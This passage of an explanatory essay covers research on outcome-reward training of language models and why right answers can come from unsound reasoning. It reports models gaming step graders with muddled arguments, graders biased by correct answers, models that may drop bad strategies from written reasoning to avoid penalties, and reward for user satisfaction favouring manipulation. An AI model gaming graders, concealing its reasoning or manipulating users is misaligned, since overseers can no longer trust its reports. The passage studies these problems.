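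More capable models from 2025 also made such mistakes. The researchers chose 32 questions that their small model had only ever answered correctly through unsound reasoning. GPT-5 got 29 of them right, but used unsound reasoning on 4 of those 29. o4-mini got 25 right and used unsound reasoning on 12 of those. Unsound reasoning would presumably be less common on ordinary questions, because the researchers had picked ones that invite shortcuts.

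### Reasoning that doesn't affect the answer

A model may also write reasoning that has little to do with its answer. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, measured this by cutting the reasoning short at each point and making the model answer immediately. If the final answer was as probable at the start as at the end, the reasoning made no difference. They also removed the answer from the reasoning and gave the rest to a second model, with and without the original question, to see whether it reached the same answer. If the second model needed the question, the reasoning was incomplete.

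After outcome-reward training, a 3-billion-parameter model's written reasoning affected its answers less on 19 of 40 tasks and was less complete on 17. On tasks where both measures ended up low, a model trained to answer directly improved about as much, so the first model may have learned to solve these tasks without using what it wrote. It could still have learned a correct rule, just as an adult who remembers 7 × 8 can write out the repeated addition without needing it.

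Both measures rose reliably on the tasks where training raised accuracy by more than 50 percentage points. The model presumably couldn't do these tasks without working them out, so outcome reward favoured reasoning that helped.

### When outcome reward favours sound reasoning

We have seen that outcome reward can favour sound reasoning if it leads to right answers more often than unsound reasoning does. Wen and colleagues prove this for GRPO and show how strong the effect is. Suppose sound reasoning succeeds at rate *α* and unsound reasoning at rate *β*, and the model reasons soundly with probability *p*. With large groups of answers, the average score for sound reasoning is

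(1 − *p*)(*α* − *β*)/*σ*,

where *σ* is the standard deviation of the rewards. Suppose a model uses the "altogether" rule on half its attempts and reads the story on the other half. On our practice set, *α* is .92 and *β* is .90, so reading the story gets an average score of about .035. On a set where only half the problems need addition, *β* falls to .50 and the score rises to about .46. The same final-answer check therefore favours sound reasoning about 13 times as strongly once the problems stop suiting the shortcut.

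If the model misread more stories and reading succeeded only 85% of the time, the score on the practice set would be negative and training would favour the keyword rule. The theorem's assumption would then be false, though the theorem itself would still hold. Uesato and colleagues expect the assumption to hold more often in mathematics than elsewhere, because a wrong step usually spoils the answer. But if a model earns reward for satisfied users, manipulating them may work better than helping them.

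*The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models* (2026) found something like this split within mathematics. It used another model to score the reasoning, and only in solutions with right answers. On problems the model being trained could learn, its reasoning improved substantially early in training, but on many problems it failed to learn, the reasoning behind its occasional right answers stayed poor.

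A model may learn to reason soundly more often without getting better at recognising mistakes. In *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, Bangera and Gupta (2026) planted errors in reasoning and tried to detect them from the internal activity of a 1-billion-parameter model at 13 points during outcome-reward training. Given a faulty example and a sound one, their detector ranked them correctly about 80% to 84% of the time, with no clear improvement as training went on. The result comes from one small model. It is compatible with Wen and colleagues' theorem, which concerns only how often a model reasons soundly.

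### Giving people feedback on their planning

The obvious remedy is to give feedback on the reasoning. Callaway, Jain and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Leveraging artificial intelligence to improve people's planning strategies*, using the spider game. Each click in the game reveals a step in the player's planning, and a computer can give feedback on that step.

The computer first calculates *Q*(*b*, *c*), the long-run value of making click *c* when the player knows *b*. The cost of a poor click is the difference between the best available click and the one she made:

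loss = max<sub>*c*′</sub> *Q*(*b*, *c*′) − *Q*(*b*, *c*).

If the best click is worth $12 and a player's click is worth $9, the loss is $3. After a poor click, she has to wait, and the game highlights where she should have looked. As in Jain and colleagues' experiment, some other players got feedback only on their moves, and others got none.

All of them then took a test without feedback. In the table, 0 is the score for choosing routes at random, and 100 is the score of the best strategy or a close approximation to it.

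| Test | Feedback on planning | Feedback on moves | No feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same game | 94.4 | 73.5 | 77.0 |
| Longer flight-planning game | 74.6 | 57.0 | 57.5 |
| Flight-planning game a day later | 81.2 | 49.0 | 57.6 |
| Planning a cheap road trip | 52.2 | 48.8 | 43.9 |

Feedback on planning clearly helped in the first three tests, and the benefit lasted at least a day. Almost everyone who got it learned to look at the ends of the routes first. In the first test, they did this on 97.7% of trials, compared with about 65% in the other groups. The benefit was much smaller in the road-trip task, where players looked up hotel prices. There, feedback on planning was not reliably better than feedback on moves.

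In another experiment, neither the waiting nor the highlighting reliably helped on its own. Players scored 87.5 with both, 77.7 with only the waiting, 71.8 with only the highlighting and 75.8 with no feedback. Information about the right step was therefore not enough, at least in this game.

People also kept using the strategy in a new environment where it had no particular advantage. They had learned a good procedure without learning when to use it, much as a child learns to keep the common denominator when adding fractions and then does the same when multiplying them. Feedback on steps can keep people from mistaking a false rule for a good one during practice, but they still need varied problems to learn where a good rule stops working.

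### Reasoning written for the grader

Rewarding steps can backfire if the grader doesn't recognise good reasoning. In *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026) trained a half-billion-parameter model on grade-school problems. They rewarded one version for its final answer, another for the share of its steps that matched calculations in a reference solution, and others for a mixture of the two.

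| Reward | Right final answers | Valid reasoning (45 problems) |
|---|---|---|
| Final answer only | 53.75% | 40% |
| Steps only | 63.73% | 22% |
| 90% steps, 10% final answer | 61.10% | 60% |

Step rewards improved accuracy by about 10 percentage points, but the model trained on them alone wrote valid reasoning less often. For this model, the results contradict the paper's summary, which says that step rewards made the reasoning more valid. Its solutions also tended to be too long and self-contradictory. The grader compared numbers with a reference solution and didn't check whether one step followed from another, so the model could earn credit for the right calculations in a muddled argument.

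Adding a small reward for the final answer was associated with much better reasoning, perhaps because it trained the model to carry its calculations through to a conclusion. But 22% of 45 problems is only ten solutions and 60% is 27, so the sizes of these differences are uncertain. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) says that, in general, badly specified step rewards are easier to exploit than outcome rewards.

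Mang and colleagues had more success with a grader that assessed the whole argument. They used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to write a marking scheme for each problem, and trained a smaller model to score solutions from 0 to 10 with these schemes. When this score replaced the final-answer reward, miracle steps fell from 175 to 50. Given 1,024 attempts at each problem from a 2024 mathematics competition, the model found at least one sound solution for 62.6% of the problems, up from 26.7%.

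Gemini also judged which solutions were sound, so the model may partly have learned to write solutions that Gemini rates highly. The researchers had people check a sample of Gemini's verdicts and found no sign of bias towards the new model. However, of the solutions that received full marks from the grader used in training, 17.6% had unsound reasoning. A model trained for long enough might learn to write more such solutions.

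A right answer can also bias a language model used as a grader. *An Enigma of Artificial Reason* (2026) trained a detector to tell from a model's internal activity whether the reasoning in its context was valid. When invalid reasoning ended in a valid answer, the detector was right less than half the time. A model that grades steps might then approve bad ones because the answer is right, which would reduce process feedback to outcome feedback. Developers could guard against this by hiding the final answer from the grader.

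A grader trained only on outcomes can sometimes judge steps. Uesato and colleagues trained a model to predict, after each step, whether a solution would end in the right answer. Its predictions agreed with people's judgements of the steps 85% of the time, but with the actual outcomes only 77% of the time. Recognising a good step was apparently easier for the model than working out the answer. When the researchers used these predictions as the reward instead of the final answer, the share of right answers whose solutions contained a wrong step fell from 12.4% to 5.5%. They warn that this may work only in subjects like mathematics, where bad steps seldom lead to right answers.

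Yu and colleagues added a reward for reasoning that affected the model's answer and let another model work out that answer. They did not grade individual steps. Accuracy stayed about the same as with outcome reward alone, but both measures of reasoning improved. Training briefly on good worked solutions before using outcome reward also helped.

All of these methods give a model some incentive to tailor its written reasoning to whoever reads it. For example, if a grader penalises suspicious steps, the model can increase its reward by dropping the bad strategy or by no longer writing it down. OpenAI stated in September 2026 that its automated graders do not see the chain of thought during training. A model trained this way can't increase its reward by making its reasoning look good to the grader, but the grader also can't tell when the model reaches a right answer by a false rule.
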